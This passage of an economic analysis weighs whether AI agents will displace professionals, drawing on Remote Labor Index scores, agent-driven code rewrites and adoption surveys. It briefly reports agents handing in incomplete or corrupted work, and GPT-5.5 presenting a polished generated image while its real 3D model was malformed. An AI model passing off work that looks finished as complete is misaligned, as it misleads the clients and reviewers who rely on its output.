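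Computer user support tasks are about as separable as those of customer service, and BLS expects the occupation to lose 3.5% of its jobs by 2035. If it instead keeps growing while AI gets better at solving technical problems, separability matters less than the contrast between programmers and developers suggests.

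## Whether displacement is only delayed: AI capability and adoption

Professionals may have kept their jobs simply because, until recently, AI wasn't good enough to do their work or too few firms used it. If so, bundled tasks, growing demand and legal rules may have mattered less than they seem to have, and the job losses could still come. AI's abilities have improved quickly. On a test made up of whole freelance projects, the highest success rate of any AI agent rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

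### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. They bought past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single projects, and added some from other sources. Each of the 240 projects consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 29 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

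An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and judge whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects in which at least two of the three say yes.

| Model | Reported | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | 6.3% |
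| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last model in the table accounts for about half of the total rise. With only 240 projects, chance could move that model's score by about six points in either direction, which is small compared with a gain of 39 points.

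Many of the early failures were crude. Mazeika and colleagues report that over a third of the agents' submissions were incomplete and about 18% contained corrupted files. Some agents submitted eight-second videos when the project called for eight minutes.

Part of the improvement came from giving the agents more resources. In 2025 they spent an average of $2.34 on each project. By mid-2026 the testers gave them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a second agent to criticise the work, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The models themselves have improved by less than the scores suggest. An employer can pay for the same resources, but one that only gives its staff a chatbot probably won't get these results.

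### Why use could jump suddenly

AI may not be worth using if it often fails, even when each attempt is cheap. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $50, and checking the result takes $20 worth of the client's time. A client who tries AI first spends $70, plus $200 for the freelancer if the attempt fails.

| Success rate | Average cost of trying AI first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $265 |
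| 15.8% | $238 |
| 41.3% | $187 |

Trying AI first pays only if it succeeds more than 35% of the time (70/200). In this example, the sixfold improvement between October 2025 and mid-2026 would not have changed clients' choice, but another sixfold improvement would. Real clients can guess which projects suit AI and try it only on those, so use should spread more gradually than in the example. Still, the example gives a good reason not to infer much from the lack of job losses while AI was improving but still failed at most projects.

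### What the projects leave out

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture, audio, web development and data analysis. It includes some business law, but Mazeika and colleagues dropped most legal categories because the files contain private information. They also left out back-end development, the parts of a program that users don't see, because judges could not easily check it in a web browser. The index therefore provides fairly little direct evidence about lawyers or most software engineers, and none about radiologists.

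The index also leaves out open-ended contracts and work that requires talking to clients, working in a team or using a client's live systems. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that every brief contained all the information needed to finish the project, and told the agents not to ask questions. The agents therefore didn't have to decide what to make, which is the part of an engineer's job that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last. Because of these omissions, an agent could pass every project in the index and still be unable to do a whole job.

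The evaluation also doesn't require anyone to rely on the work. The judges took about 11 minutes on average to decide whether a client would accept it. A client may accept a floor plan that turns out to be wrong when the builders arrive, and would then want a person or firm to take responsibility for the mistake.

Mazeika and colleagues' results make AI look worse than it is because the researchers excluded most writing projects. They did so because AI could already do many of these projects, so including them would have revealed little about progress.

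The index does have evidence on how hard it is to check AI's work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch this, a reviewer had to open the 3D model in the right program and know what to look for. As long as checking takes this kind of skill, firms that hand work to agents will still need skilled people to review it, though probably fewer than they needed to do the work.

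AI agents' success rates did not fall as the time a professional needed for a project went up, so long projects alone do not protect a profession from displacement. Agents finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, both of which a professional can do quickly.

Design projects make up much of the index, and Levanon found that art and design jobs shrank relative to others between 2023 and 2025, when agents could complete almost none of the index's projects. Either AI reduced employment by making designers faster, long before it could replace one, or something else caused the decline. If AI was the cause, low scores on the index don't mean that jobs are safe.

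### Two large rewrites

The most impressive examples of what agents can do in software are two rewrites of large programs from one programming language into another. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. Bun was crashing and leaking memory because it was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. The language Rust catches many memory mistakes before a program runs. Sumner rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days with Claude, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken a small team a full year.

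The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in Zig into Rust, and had agents turn the results into written guides.
2. Agents tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. One agent translated each file, and at least two others, who saw only the changes, looked for reasons why they were wrong.
4. Agents fixed the code until it compiled, and then until it passed Bun's existing tests.

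At first the agents kept interfering with one another's files, so Sumner had to change their instructions. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read their output, looked for problems and corrected the process instead of fixing code by hand. The programmer Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which suggests that not every engineer could have directed the agents. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Fable 5 that wasn't yet on sale.

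GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. The new version has over 800,000 lines, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the migration took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. One engineer, Stephen Toub, directed most of the work with a team in support. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports Toub's estimate that the work required about $120,000 in AI fees and three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub thinks it would have taken a whole team a year or two without agents.

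If Sumner's small team means three people, the rewrite of Bun replaced roughly 700 working days with 11, a gain of about sixtyfold. Developers in the GitHub data who adopted interactive agents published only 20% more releases. The gap is so large because a rewrite avoids most of the usual bottlenecks. Nobody has to decide what the program should do, because the old program already does it. Checking the new version of Bun was also unusually easy, because the tests make about a million separate checks and, being written in TypeScript, worked without changes.

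Most software work has no such answer key. Engineer's Codex points out that in a new product nobody can test whether a feature should exist or whether a screen feels right. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss undocumented behavior in the old program. The sixtyfold gain is therefore close to the best case and does not generalize to a whole engineering department.

The saved team-years were also not lost jobs, because without AI neither company would have hired a team to do the rewrite. Sumner says that a year without improvements for users was not realistic, so the alternative to a rewrite was to keep Zig and enforce stricter coding rules. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". This is what elastic demand would look like inside a firm, except that agents did most of the new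 work.

### How widely people use AI

A capable model has no effect on employment if nobody uses it for the work. In March 2026, the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory compared what AI could do with what people used it for. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory do or speed up about 94% of tasks, but observed exposure, which accounts for actual use, was only about 33%.

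The two numbers measure different things, so the gap of 61 points is not a forecast of job losses still to come. Observed exposure covers only the use of Claude, and counts help with a task for less than doing the whole task. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and workers hand two to Claude and use its help with four others. If help counts half as much, observed exposure is 40%, although workers use AI for 60% of their tasks. The higher figure also includes tasks that AI only speeds up, so a developer whose observed exposure reached 94% might still have plenty of work.

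Surveys also show that many businesses and workers use AI rarely or not at all. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

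The first two numbers can both be true. Most businesses are small, so a minority of them can employ a majority of workers, and people also use chatbots that their employers never bought. The 16% is probably the most relevant to displacement, because someone who asks a chatbot for help every few months is not doing much less work as a result.

AI use has also had little visible effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, no higher than in the previous survey. If AI were letting many companies do the same work with far fewer people, more of them should have reported an effect. However, companies could be spending some of the savings on AI and training, and they may not know how much of their profit to attribute to AI.

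Low adoption is least convincing as an explanation for the limited displacement in software. More than 60% of businesses in computing and publishing use AI, and developers took up coding agents quickly, yet there are more developers than before. The slump at software companies is weak evidence of displacement by AI because it began well before good coding agents existed.

For law, late adoption explains more. Many lawyers barely use the AI tools their firms have bought, and hourly billing gives them little reason to hurry.

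### How much of the record predates capable agents

Much of the evidence that professionals have kept their jobs predates the models people now worry about. The employer survey used for most counts of individual occupations ends in May 2025, five months before the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The GitHub data on releases end in March 2026, and the ADP payroll records used to study young workers end in mid-2026. Only a few series, such as legal-services payrolls, extend into autumn 2026, and none is recent enough to measure the effect of a model released in November.

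The record is good evidence that the AI of 2023 to 2025 did not cause mass job losses in these professions, but weak evidence about what the AI of late 2026 will do. That doesn't mean losses are coming, because chatbots could already speed up legal drafting and coding a lot in those years, and something other than limited capability kept firms from using most of that speedup to cut staff.

### Two views of what happens next

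On one view, displacement will follow capability after a delay. Mazeika and colleagues explain why AI could differ from earlier machines. When electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those workers could move to tasks that calculators couldn't do. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, and could take over new kinds of remote work as they appeared. If so, the history of cloth or bank branches is little reassurance. But the argument depends on an AI that can do all of today's remote work, and a model that fails more than half of a fairly favourable selection of that work can't yet do it all.

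Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the other view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They contrast this with the belief, which they attribute to many AI executives, that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles. They also reject the opposite aim of protecting existing professions and procedures from change. They want to study bottlenecks and often remove them, so their view does not imply that today's jobs will last.

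*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in fields where safety matters, the AI in use lags decades behind the best available methods. Its example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. This is a good argument about hospitals, but it applies less well to work where a mistake wastes an hour of someone's time. Coding agents, for example, went from novelty to routine in about a year.

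Part of the disagreement is about AI's abilities. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The rewrites of Bun and Copilot fit this view well, since both could be checked by running tests. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because scores have risen steeply even though people judge its projects as a whole and there is often no single right answer. But each project has a fixed brief, so the index doesn't test whether agents can work out what a client needs. If scores on work that requires this started rising as fast, Kapoor and colleagues' case would depend much more on organisations alone.

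### What would separate them by the end of 2028

Another rise in the Remote Labor Index would not show which view is right, because AI improves under both. The views differ on what happens outside the tests. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements about what each view implies for the next two years.

| Measure | Latest figure | If job losses are only delayed | If organisations set the pace |
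|---|---|---|---|
| American employees who use AI daily | 16% | Over 35% | 20% to 30% |
| Companies reporting an effect on profit | 37% | Over 60% | 40% to 50% |
| Software releases after adopting agents | +20% | Several times higher | Still far behind the growth in code |
| Employment of experienced staff in exposed jobs | Up about 10% since late 2022 | Falling | Flat or rising |
| Total employment of developers and lawyers | Growing | Falling, first at firms that use AI most | Flat or growing, with slow changes in the work |

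The row on experienced staff is probably the most informative about employment. Hiring fewer juniors fits both views, since a cautious firm can do it based only on expectations. Firms would dismiss experienced people, or not replace those who leave, on a large scale only if AI could really take over their work or business was bad.

A recession would make it harder to tell which view was right, because employment would fall regardless. Comparing firms in the same industry would then help. If AI was responsible, the firms that had reorganised around it should maintain their output with fewer people, while the others cut both output and staff.

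Freelance work offers an earlier and clearer test, because a company can buy a logo or a short animation from an AI instead of a freelancer without restructuring a department, changing its billing or persuading a regulator. If limited AI capability has been the main obstacle, spending on human freelancers in the index's categories should drop sharply by 2028, and salaried jobs should follow. If freelancers lose work but salaried professionals doing similar tasks keep theirs, organisational barriers are the better explanation for the delay. If freelancers keep most of their work even as agents pass 60% or 80% of the projects, clients are paying for something the index doesn't measure.
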